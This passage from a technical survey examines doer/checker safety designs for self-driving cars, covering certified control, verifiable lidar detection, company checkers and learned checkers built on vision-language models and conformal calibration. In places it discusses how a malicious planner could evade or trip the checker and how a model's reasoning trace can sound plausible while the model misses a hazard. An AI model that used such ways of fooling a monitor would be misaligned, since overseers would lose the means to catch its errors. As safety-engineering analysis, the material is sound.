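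The idea has also spread to railways. In shunting yards in Germany, one sign tells a train to stop, and a similar one turned by 45 degrees tells it that the track is free. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, had a neural network submit the part of the image in which it had found a sign. The checker looked for two shapes of similar size and measured their angle. They tried three versions of the network on 28,283 artificially generated images:

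| Network | False recognitions without checker | With checker | Correct recognitions without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The checker removed almost all the false recognitions but also rejected 10 to 15 per cent of the correct ones. Each check took 0.7 milliseconds. This is good evidence that a small checker can catch a network's mistakes when the object has a precise definition, as a standardised sign does, but pedestrians have no such definition. The checker also cannot detect a sign that the network has missed, and Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified its code.

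*Planning to Stop* (2026), a paper on robots that must come to rest at a goal, groups certified control with proof-carrying code, an older technique in which a program comes with a safety proof that the computer checks before running it. The paper's robot planner also separates proposing a motion from checking it.

### What a certificate cannot establish

The lidar certificate rules out only obstacles that are both too wide and too tall to fit between readings. A thin post can stand between two neighboring readings in the same row, and a horizontal bar can fit between two rows. Horizontal bars are the greater problem because the rows are much further apart than the readings within each row.

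An object's size and shape also do not determine how dangerous it is. A paper bag can block the same pulses as a falling rock, and the checker would brake for either. An engineer could permit larger gaps to avoid braking for bags, but the checker would then accept paths into rocks of the same size. Jackson and colleagues point out that certified control did not create this trade-off and lets designers choose their own thresholds. This is fair, but the trade-off remains, so certified control does not completely escape the "choose two" problem. A lidar certificate remains verifiable by treating harmless and dangerous objects alike, which makes it less tolerant.

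A bug in the doer can also cause a false intervention. An ordinary checker accepts a safe path even if the doer chose it for bad reasons, but a certified-control checker also requires a valid certificate. If the certificate software failed once in a hundred hours and the car braked each time, false interventions would be 10,000 times as frequent as the earlier harm-rate calculation allowed. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose code has failed, but admit that this is a problem when stopping is risky. On a motorway, a malicious doer could cause a dangerous stop by withholding its certificates. The certificate software may therefore need to be quite reliable to prevent unnecessary stops, even though it does not need high integrity to prevent misses.

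Jackson and colleagues' most basic assumption is that the doer's designers can justify its decisions with a logical argument. A learned planner that turns sensor data directly into a path may not meet this assumption, because it may produce no intermediate results to support its choice. Designers could add a separate program, outside the trusted base, that collects lidar readings along the proposed path to show that it is currently clear. But the readings could not prove that a pedestrian at the kerb will stay there. The checker still needs assumptions about behaviour for such predictions, and Jackson and colleagues suggest including the RSS rules in certificates.

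### Checking only whether an obstacle exists

Another way to simplify a checker is to give it its own perception but a much easier task. Researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere, including Sha, the originator of Simplex, propose that the checker detect whether an obstacle exists without identifying it. They argue in *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that when one network learns both tasks together, an error in identification can cause an error in detection. One of their examples is the Uber software, which kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.

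Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, argue that a car can avoid collisions by detecting which parts of the road are occupied, without separating one obstacle from the next or telling a car from a wall. For each obstacle, the checker needs only the distance, within a known margin of error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. The strict limit applies to overestimating the distance, because underestimating it may cause unnecessary braking but not a collision.

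They analysed an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering, which uses geometry instead of a neural network. It calculates the slope from each reading to the next in a vertical column, starting with the lowest. The slope is close to zero on level ground and rises sharply where the pulses hit an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm classifies that reading and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

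Engineers can calculate what this method will detect. A laser beam that leaves a scanner at height h and points down at an angle ξ is at height h − D·tan ξ after a distance D. If the scanner is 2.18 metres above the road and the beam points down by 2 degrees, the beam is about 44 centimetres above the road at 50 metres. Bansal and colleagues proved that the algorithm always detects an upright obstacle tall enough to reflect two beams, and sometimes detects one that reflects a single beam. For the scanner in a public dataset from Waymo, the minimum detectable height was below half a metre throughout the 75-metre range. Bansal and colleagues also extended the analysis to sloping surfaces, obstacles raised off the ground and measurement errors. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network that detects objects in images.

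They then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the dataset. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough from the car for the main scanner and posed a risk of collision. The algorithm clearly detected 7,402 of these, and the researchers examined the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real obstacle or out of place, and in 10 the algorithm had detected one vehicle as two pieces. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the 7,565 obstacles.

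Many of the 7,565 cases showed the same vehicle in successive frames, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.04 per cent, a bound more than 100 times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the harm-rate calculation. The proof is therefore stronger evidence, but only while its assumptions hold.

The verification also covers only part of the software. Bansal and colleagues verified the part that makes the checker sensitive. The complete algorithm also includes steps that make it tolerant by filtering out noise and reducing false detections, but they left those steps for future work. This is roughly what one would expect from the "choose two" argument.

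### From detection to braking

In *Perception Simplex* (2022), the same group built the algorithm into a checker for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The checker compares its own obstacles with the doer's. If the doer has missed one that the car could hit before it is able to stop, the checker brakes. Because the checker can rely on detecting obstacles only up to a certain distance, it must also limit the car's speed:

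v = √((bρ)² + 2bD) − bρ

This is the earlier stopping-distance formula solved for speed, with D as the distance available for stopping. In the simulated car, b was 7.5 m/s², the delay ρ was 0.01 seconds and the obstacle was 0.75 metres high. The limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a D of only about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. With the example car's weaker brakes and half-second delay, the limit would be about 12 m/s (44 km/h). A lidar with more lasers would raise the limit.

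The researchers ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle, and in a third of these they deleted the vehicle from the doer's list of obstacles. Below the speed limit, the outcomes in this group matched those of a car that braked from the start, so the only collisions were ones that braking could not have prevented. Above the limit, the checker sometimes detected the vehicle too late. In a separate test with an obstacle in the next lane, false detections caused some unnecessary braking, but the effect on speed was small.

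This checker compares lists of obstacles but does not judge the doer's path, so a malicious doer could report the truck correctly and still drive into it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The checker brakes while the doer has not detected the deer, but releases the brakes once the doer detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. They defend this because swerving or braking might cause a worse collision, which the checker cannot judge. To use a QM planner, a designer would have to add a check on the path, such as RSS.

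The group later applied the method to air taxis in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023). There the checker compares each lidar distance with the known distance to the landing site, and a shorter reading indicates an obstacle.

Intel researchers Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) tested a simple checker of this general kind in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*. The checker divided the area around the car into squares, marked those in which lidar found something, and compared them with the doer's list of objects. It also tested for physically implausible motion. Together the two tests ran in about 31 milliseconds on a modest processor of a type suitable for ASIL-rated systems. With half-metre squares, the lidar test found about 90 per cent of position errors larger than 0.7 metres. Many of the errors it missed involved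 objects hidden from the scanner, so the rate might be higher in practice, but Buerkle and colleagues accept that a checker simpler than the doer can detect only some of the doer's perception errors.

Bad weather is a harder problem for all these lidar checkers. Bansal and colleagues' proof assumes that every pulse returns from the first solid object it meets, and rain, snow, dust and fog can break this assumption. A snowflake can reflect a pulse early and make the checker brake unnecessarily. Certified control lets the doer discard such readings, but the checker still needs enough readings from beyond the stopping distance. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a 75-metre range shrinks to 7.5 metres or 75 centimetres. No selection of readings can then show that the next 50 metres are clear.

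## Checkers in cars and robotaxis that use learned planners

Certified control and Perception Simplex have run on model cars and in simulators. Four companies that build learned planners for public roads describe their own checkers: Mobileye, the robotaxi operators Zoox and Waymo, and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which supplies Mercedes-Benz. Their descriptions appear mostly in blog posts, slides, job advertisements and patents, which outline each checker but don't give enough detail to assess it.

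### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, runs two complete driving systems, or stacks, at the same time. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes one as an AI-driven end-to-end system and the other as a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Mercedes-Benz uses the software in its CLA. NVIDIA calls the feature "Level 2++", a marketing term for driver assistance that covers a whole journey under the driver's supervision, so the driver is the backup for both stacks.

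RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks between the two stacks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts. This evaluator may be the component that picks the stack, which would make it the checker and the classical stack the fallback.

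NVIDIA has not published the evaluator's rule, which determines whether the evaluator can catch the learned model's errors. Suppose the learned model misses a stationary truck. An evaluator that compares the proposed path with the classical stack's obstacles can reject the path, provided the classical stack has detected the truck. An evaluator that relies on the learned model's own confidence may well approve the path, because a network that has missed a truck can still assign high confidence to an empty road. *NVIDIA Alpamayo and the AI case for L4 autonomy*, from the engineering firm Spyrosoft, describes a third arrangement, in which each stack continuously "bounds" the other. If that means the learned stack can restrict the classical one, a faulty learned planner could block the manoeuvre meant to protect against its errors.

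NVIDIA says that Alpamayo 2 Super, part of its Alpamayo family of learned driving models, outputs a path together with a "reasoning trace" that gives insight into why it chose the path. Engineers can use the traces to find out whether a mistake began in perception or in reasoning. A trace is much weaker evidence than a certificate of signed lidar readings, because the network generates it and can produce a sensible-sounding reason for driving on even when it has missed the truck.

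The second stack may use machine learning even though it is called "classical". Engineers generally use that word for software with separate perception, prediction and planning modules, and the perception modules often contain neural networks. The car in the San Francisco demonstration that RoboHorizon describes had cameras and radar but no lidar. A classical stack in that car could not use the geometric lidar methods that Bansal and colleagues analysed, and would probably need a neural network to recognise obstacles in camera images.

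### Zoox's Collision Avoidance System

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over. Zoox's safety case framework, published that month, describes an extra collision-checking layer that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to check the main system's planned path and intervenes if it finds the path unsafe (Zoox, 2026).

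Zoox's job advertisements give more detail about this layer, the Collision Avoidance System (CAS). In an advertisement for a director to run it, Zoox listed its inputs as lidar, radar, cameras, long-wave infrared (which detects heat) and the main system's planned path. In another, for a Senior Machine Learning Engineer, Zoox described a combination of "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning" that checks the path for near-collisions.

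kvynlim (2026), in *Zoox Perception Stack*, a compilation from public sources that includes some inference, divides the work between two programs. The first uses geometry, without machine learning, to find out whether anything solid lies in the planned path. The second, called the Safety Net, is learned. RJ He, Zoox's director of perception, describes it as detecting objects all around the vehicle and predicting their movement over a short time. If it considers a collision too likely, it triggers an emergency stop.

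A worked example suggests why Zoox might want both. A car travelling at 10 m/s, with the same half-second delay and 5 m/s² braking as in the earlier examples, needs 15 metres to stop. A cyclist 18 metres ahead is 4 metres to the side of the car's path and riding towards it at 4 m/s. A check for objects already in the path finds nothing for one second. By then the car is 8 metres away, and even with braking it hits the cyclist at about 30 km/h. A checker that predicts the cyclist's movement can brake at once and stop with 3 metres to spare. But prediction is one of the hardest parts of driving software, and a wrong prediction can make the car brake for someone who was going to stop at the kerb.

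Zoox's patents describe possible safe actions. *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2021) describes a secondary system that validates the primary one and can control the vehicle to avoid a collision. *Reference Trajectory Validating and Collision Checking Management*, a filing on a similar arrangement, covers a car that has drifted off its planned path. The secondary computer predicts the route the car will take back to the path and checks that route for collisions. The car then follows either the planned path or a "stop trajectory". In another Zoox patent, the system keeps paths in a queue for checking and takes account of error reports from other safety components. These patents cover what Zoox might build, so its robotaxis may work differently.

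Two recalls suggest some of the CAS's limits. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox acknowledged that a stationary or very slow vehicle might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off, a hazard similar to the one in the Cruise collision. The filing mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but the CAS evidently could not be relied on to keep the vehicle still. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026)). No part of the system, including the CAS, kept the car out of the smoke, which is not an obstacle that a car can collide with.

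The record on unnecessary braking is less clear. After an investigation of unexpected hard braking, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. In one case, according to a chronology published by NHTSA, a motorcycle came up quickly from behind and the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision". Either a collision checker or a planner could make this kind of mistake, and Zoox attributed it only to its automated driving software as a whole.

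### Waymo's onboard validation layer

Waymo also rejects letting one network drive unchecked. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He points out that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car on the road cannot try again.

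Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws. The layer blocks any path that breaks one of these limits or risks a collision. This defines unsafe more broadly than RSS does, since the physical limits could include the grip needed for a bend.

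Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it incorporates reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI, but does not explain which parts are learned. A few lines of arithmetic can check whether the tyres have enough grip for a path, but traffic law is harder to express that way. For example, a car may need to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry, and whether that is acceptable depends on the scene. If a network makes such judgements, how firmly the limits hold depends on how the network interprets the road.

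It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company's foundation model, the large network from which it derives the onboard driving software, produces both paths for the car and "signals for trajectory validation". The model also outputs explicit descriptions of objects and road features, which Waymo says make safety validation possible while the car drives. These descriptions make a path easier to check than one from a network with no intermediate results. But if the validation layer relies on them, it will also miss any truck that the model missed.

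Waymo's cars may have another safeguard. *Waymo's Backup Systems* (Let's Talk Self-Driving, undated) lists independent collision avoidance systems that constantly scan the road, as well as duplicate brakes and steering. Waymo has not explained how these systems relate to the newer validation layer, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

The company reports more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This is good evidence for the safety of the complete system, but it does not measure how well the checker works. That would require knowing how many paths the checker rejected, how many of those were actually unsafe, and how many unsafe paths it let through.

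### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye starts from the problem of combining several sensors. A cautious system could brake whenever any of three sensors signals a need to, but Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* reports the company's objection that this triples the likelihood of unnecessary braking. A majority vote causes fewer false interventions but works only for yes-or-no questions. In Mobileye's example, three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight, so there is no majority.

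Mobileye's answer is to give the three systems different jobs. The primary produces an output, such as a path or the position of the lane. The guardian judges whether that output is valid. If it is not, the car uses the output of the third system, the fallback. Mobileye's slides state that if each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². The result follows from the three ways in which the car can end up with a wrong output:

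- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects it, but the fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, again with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³, which is the probability that at least two of three voters are wrong. If each system errs once in 10,000 outputs, the combination errs about three times in 100 million.

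The result depends on all three systems being good. Let p, g and f be the separate error probabilities of the primary, guardian and fallback. The combined error is pg + p(1 − g)f + (1 − p)gf. If the primary has no assurance at all, p has to be 1, and the expression reduces to g + (1 − g)f. The benefit of squaring disappears, and the guardian and fallback have to meet the whole target alone. The reduced expression has the same form as the harm-rate calculation for a checker with a complete definition of unsafe, where g is the chance of a miss and f is the chance that the safe action fails.

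Independence matters just as much. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that two separate self-driving systems would make a car safer and allow it to be deployed sooner. The arithmetic makes earlier deployment plausible. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a whole system errs at most three times in 100 million outputs takes about 100 million correct outputs in a row. Showing with the same confidence that one of its two subsystems errs at most once in 10,000 takes only about 30,000.

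But testing the parts separately provides no evidence that they fail independently. Suppose one in a hundred of the primary's errors is of a kind the guardian always misses. The two then fail together once in a million outputs, more than 30 times as often as the formula predicts, and 30,000 test outputs would contain too few errors to reveal the correlation. *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?* (Yoshida, 2018) already asked how anyone could validate the safety of such a car.

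Mobileye's use of different sensors should help. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, that each build a full model of the scene. Glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar. Different sensors help less when both development teams make the same wrong assumption about how a cyclist will behave. Mobileye has not published which channel the guardian uses, or whether the guardian is a neural network.

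The main points that the four companies have disclosed are as follows:

| | NVIDIA | Zoox | Waymo | Mobileye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's input | Not published | Planned path and data from four kinds of sensor | Planned paths; other inputs not published | Primary's output; other inputs not published |
| Own perception | In the classical stack | Yes | Unclear | Two separate channels, but the guardian's source is not published |
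| Machine learning in the checker | Not published | In part | Yes | Not published |
| Definition of unsafe | Not published | Predicted collision | Breach of physical limits or traffic law, or risk of collision | Output that the guardian judges invalid |
| Replacement command | Probably the classical stack's path | Braking or steering | Not published | Fallback's output |

None of the four has published an integrity rating, a code size or an error rate for its checker.

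### Platform ratings and function ratings

The ASIL D rating that NVIDIA advertises applies to its operating system, DriveOS, not to the driving stacks. Kani reports that DriveOS 6.0 conforms to ASIL D, and Turing Post explains that DRIVE AV, which contains both stacks, runs on top of it.

In a doer/checker design, a highly rated operating system can keep each program out of the others' memory and guarantee each one its share of processor time, so a QM planner cannot corrupt the checker's data or stop it from running. But the operating system does not verify the checker's calculations, so a checker that uses the wrong braking deceleration will still run normally. A rating for the checking function would have to cover both the requirement to reject any path that hits the truck and the software that detects the truck.

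NVIDIA's other credentials also need careful reading. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process. Another, TÜV Rheinland, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. That assessment is more relevant to the driving function, but Kani gives no ASIL for the classical stack. The CLA also had the best overall score of any car tested in 2025 by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation. That score covers crash protection and driver assistance in the whole car, and doesn't measure how often one stack had to correct the other.

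The name of the safety system, "Halos", is ambiguous. Turing Post uses it for the classical stack, whereas NVIDIA uses it for a wide range of things, including chips, software, development tools and an inspection laboratory. Independent assessors who have approved elements of Halos therefore may not have approved the checker.

Zoox separates the vehicle platform from driving behaviour more clearly. It follows ISO 26262 for what it calls the robot platform, meaning the sensors, computers, actuator controllers and their firmware, and assigns ASILs to the platform's safety goals. It discusses the collision checker under driving behaviour, where it relies mainly on simulation and road data to estimate how many miles the vehicle will travel per collision, injury and death. The estimate combines the risks from driving software, the platform and operations. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety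 workings* (2026) points out that Zoox has published neither its exact target nor the figure its fleet achieves.

### Whether the checker is a second driving system

Companies have two good reasons to build a second stack instead of a small checker. First, a classical stack and an end-to-end network are likely to make different mistakes, even if they are not fully independent. Second, a false intervention does less harm if the car switches to a capable substitute than if it brakes suddenly. When Mobileye's guardian wrongly rejects a path, the car follows the fallback's path, which may be just as good, so the rejection causes harm only if the fallback is also wrong.

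The objection is that the second stack must provide the assurance that the first could not. Zoox's advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* lists separate CAS teams for perception, planning, and verification and validation. The job includes developing algorithms that track moving road users and predict what they will do. These are the main tasks of a driving system, and the CAS must perform all of them to ASIL D if the main planner is to be rated QM.

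A second stack can still be simpler than the first because it does not have to choose a route, drive smoothly or look far ahead. Zoox's engineers also have to fit the CAS within tight limits on computing power. But no company has published figures showing how much simpler its checker is. Huang's figure of several thousand people for the work with Mercedes covers the whole project.

There is also little public evidence of how rigorously the companies develop their checkers. Zoox's *Senior Systems Engineer* advertisement describes a role responsible for the safety engineering of the entire CAS, including estimating the risk from its known limitations, but lists familiarity with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as a bonus. This is weak evidence, since colleagues may have that expertise, but it does not suggest that Zoox is relying on an ASIL D process for the checker.

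The companies may not need a checker that catches every error, because none of them relies on one to justify a low integrity rating for its planner. Zoox and Waymo test the complete driving system extensively and compare its safety with that of human drivers. If the planner rarely makes a dangerous mistake, a checker that catches nine out of ten of those mistakes reduces the harm ten-fold, provided its own false interventions cause little harm. Such a checker is well worth having, but it would be far from sufficient for a planner rated QM. At the illustrative rate of one unsafe output in a thousand hours, the checker would still miss one every 10,000 hours.

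## Neural networks used as checkers

Waymo and Zoox use machine learning in their checkers but have published no error rates for them. Researchers who built learned checkers in 2026 tested them in simulators or on recorded driving data, and their papers show more about what a designer gains and loses by using a neural network as the checker.

A network can help where a danger is hard to express as a rule. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a path that passes close to a pedestrian at the kerb. The path is safe if the pedestrian waits and unsafe if the pedestrian steps out. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person defines unsafe behaviour by example, watching a robot and stopping it when it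 acts unsafely. The checker later raises an alarm in states that resemble those where the person intervened.

The drawback is that engineers can't read a learned definition or prove it correct, so they need another reason to believe that the checker seldom misses an unsafe path. Marques and Feldman both use conformal prediction, a statistical method that has become popular in robotics because it doesn't require knowing how the network works.

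### What conformal calibration promises

A learned checker typically gives each path a danger score between 0 and 1, and its designers have to choose the score at which it rejects a path. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using examples of unsafe paths.

Suppose engineers collect 19 unsafe paths, and the two lowest scores the checker gives them are 0.12 and 0.31. The planner then proposes another unsafe path. If nothing sets this path apart from the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. A checker that rejects every path scoring 0.31 or more will miss the new path only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 2 in 20, or 0.1. This bound is called α. With the threshold at 0.12, the checker misses the path only if it ranks lowest, and α is 0.05.

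With n unsafe examples, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. If k is zero, the checker has to reject every path to maintain the guarantee. To avoid this with an α of 0.01, at least 99 examples are needed. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives 1/α as the approximate number for any α.

The guarantee holds however bad the network is. A network that scored paths at random would still miss only about a tenth of the unsafe ones at α = 0.1, but it would also reject about nine-tenths of the safe ones. A better network rejects fewer safe paths at the same α. In many of their tests on a driver-warning system and a robot gripper, Luo and colleagues kept unnecessary alerts below 1 per cent.

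The method assumes that the calibration examples and the new path are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. For driving, future unsafe paths must therefore come from the same mix of scenes, weather and planner errors as the examples. Retraining the planner can change its errors, so engineers would have to calibrate the checker again. A malicious planner would break the assumption by proposing only unsafe paths that the checker scores as harmless.

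Even when the assumption holds, the bound holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the true rate for any one set will differ from that average. In the example with the threshold at 0.12, there is a 38 per cent chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5 per cent and a 14 per cent chance that it exceeds 10 per cent. For this reason, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee. More data reduces this variation. With 1,000 unsafe examples and α = 0.1, the true rate would usually lie between 8 and 12 per cent.

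The bound is also an average over situations. If a tenth of all unsafe paths occur in fog, a checker that misses all of those and catches the rest satisfies α = 0.1. Luo and colleagues point out that such clusters of failures matter little to an individual driver, who will rarely encounter more than one dangerous situation, but more to a company with a large fleet. In two sets of real driving data, they found little correlation between failures.

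### Why α is far from 10⁻⁵

The bound applies only to unsafe paths, so the rate of missed unsafe paths is at most α times the rate at which the doer produces them. If α is 0.1 and the target is 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour, the planner may produce an unsafe path only once in ten million hours, which is so rare that it would hardly need a checker.

For the illustrative planner, which produces one unsafe output per thousand hours, the checker needs an α of about 10⁻⁵ and therefore about 100,000 unsafe examples for calibration. That many examples gives a guarantee only on average over possible calibration sets. Engineers would need about 300,000 for 95 per cent confidence in their particular checker. The planner would take 100 million hours to produce even 100,000 unsafe examples, and if engineers simulated them instead, the guarantee would apply only to simulated paths.

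Even with enough examples, the checker might not be usable. With 100,000 examples and α = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is the lowest score the network gives any of them. One unsafe path that the network scores as harmless, or one safe path mislabelled as unsafe, could set the threshold so low that the checker rejects almost everything.

### A vision-language model as the checker

Marques and colleagues tested conformal calibration on two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, each with about 8 billion parameters. Their checker works as follows:

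1. It draws the planned path on the image from the front camera and asks the model whether the path is safe.
2. A small classifier reads the model's internal state just before the answer and estimates the probability that the path is unsafe.
3. The checker compares this estimate with thresholds for "safe" and "unsafe", which it adjusts by giving more weight to calibration examples from similar scenes.
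4. It returns a set that may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. It raises an alarm if the set contains "unsafe".

The paths came from SimLingo, a learned planner, driving in the CARLA simulator. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The researchers set α to 0.1 and tested the checker on 15,321 frames, of which 2,489 were unsafe, from scenarios that they had not used for calibration:

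| Model | Misses before calibration | Misses after | False interventions before | False interventions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.4% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos | 60.9% | 11.6% | 1.9% | 44.5% |

Without calibration, the models approved most of the paths that led to a collision. Calibration brought them close to the 10 per cent target, but they then rejected about half of the safe paths. The verdict was "both" in more than a third of all frames. Marques and colleagues suggest that the car could reduce the harm from false interventions by responding differently to these ambiguous verdicts than to clear alarms, but they did not test this.

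Adapting the thresholds to the scene accounts for part of the improvement and part of the drawback. With one fixed threshold for each label, Qwen missed 22.5 per cent of unsafe paths and rejected 27.7 per cent of safe ones. When the researchers instead replaced the small classifier with the model's own probabilities, Qwen missed less than 1 per cent of unsafe paths but rejected 95.6 per cent of safe ones.

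Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable. Successive frames from one drive resemble each other, and the test scenarios differ from those used for calibration. The study's 40,455 frames came from 90 drives in three families of scenario. The results also depend on the settings used to compare scenes. The agreement with the target is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same checker would miss 10 per cent in a new city.

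These data could not support a much stricter α. The final calibration step used 856 unsafe frames. Even if these had been independent, the lowest α they could have supported is about 0.0012, which is more than 100 times 10⁻⁵.

### DriveVer: correcting a path instead of blocking it

*DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller network, with 34 million parameters, that shifts a doubtful path and lets the car continue. Its inputs are images from four cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the planned path. One part scores how likely the path is to need correction, and another gives the direction of the correction. If the score exceeds 0.75, the software shifts the path. The car follows the new path, which the network does not check again.

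The training data came from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. For each of 14,000 scenes, He and colleagues prepared 16 paths of varying quality and used the benchmark's formula to score them:

score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value is better. The network learned that a path needs correction unless its score out of 100 exceeds 94.8, the average for human drivers. But the score measures driving quality as well as danger. A path that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 91.7, so the network learns to correct it even though it is perfectly safe by the benchmark's measures.

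The corrections are also small. The direction vectors in the training data have a length of one, and the software multiplies the network's output by 0.5. If that output also has a length of one and the coordinates are in metres, no point on the path can move more than half a metre. Half a metre is enough to give a parked car more room, as in one of the paper's examples, but not to stop a car that would otherwise hit a truck at 20 m/s.

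He and colleagues added DriveVer to four learned planners and tested them on about 12,000 samples. The table gives each score before and after:

| Planner | Collision | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 98.2 → 98.3 | 94.7 → 94.2 | 82.2 → 84.1 | 88.1 → 89.0 |
| DrivoR | 99.0 → 99.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 90.0 → 90.1 | 93.7 → 93.8 |
| AdaThinkDrive | 98.4 → 98.2 | 95.2 → 94.5 | 84.4 → 87.3 | 90.3 → 90.9 |
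| ELF-VLA | 98.9 → 98.7 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 85.3 → 87.2 | 91.0 → 91.5 |

With DriveVer, the overall score rose for all four planners, mainly because the cars made more progress. The time-to-collision score fell slightly for all four, and the collision score fell for two. These declines are small and may be due to chance. On a newer version of the benchmark, the collision score rose for two planners and fell for the other two. The results are good evidence that DriveVer improves driving on the benchmark, but they don't show that it makes a planner safer.

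He and colleagues report no rates of misses or false interventions, and they do not discuss the method's limits. Unnecessary corrections can do harm. In one of their tests, the network corrected every path without first judging whether it needed correction, and the overall score of DrivoR, the best planner, fell from 93.7 to 93.5. Each correction takes 80 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card.

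### Comparing a model's reasoning with its path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce a short written explanation with each path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether a checker could detect unsafe paths by looking for contradictions between the explanation and the path. For example, if the explanation describes a lane change to the left and the path turns into the kerb, the checker should raise an alarm.

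The researchers collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and labelled them by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable. Most of these misdescribed the scene. For example, one described a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. The researchers tested their checkers only on the 100 pairs with reliable explanations, because a contradiction between a path and a false explanation is hard to interpret.

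Their best checker gives a language model the explanation, the path's positions and speeds, and the path's distance from the centre of the lane on a detailed map. The language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the explanation and the path agree, and the checker raises an alarm at 1 or 2. Without the distance from the lane centre, the language model often misclassified ordinary bends as unexpected manoeuvres, because a car following a bend moves sideways even when it stays in its lane.

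With Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, the checker missed two of the nine unsafe paths, a miss rate of 22 per cent, and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones, a false-intervention rate of 20 per cent. With only nine unsafe paths, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 60 per cent. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the same version missed eight.

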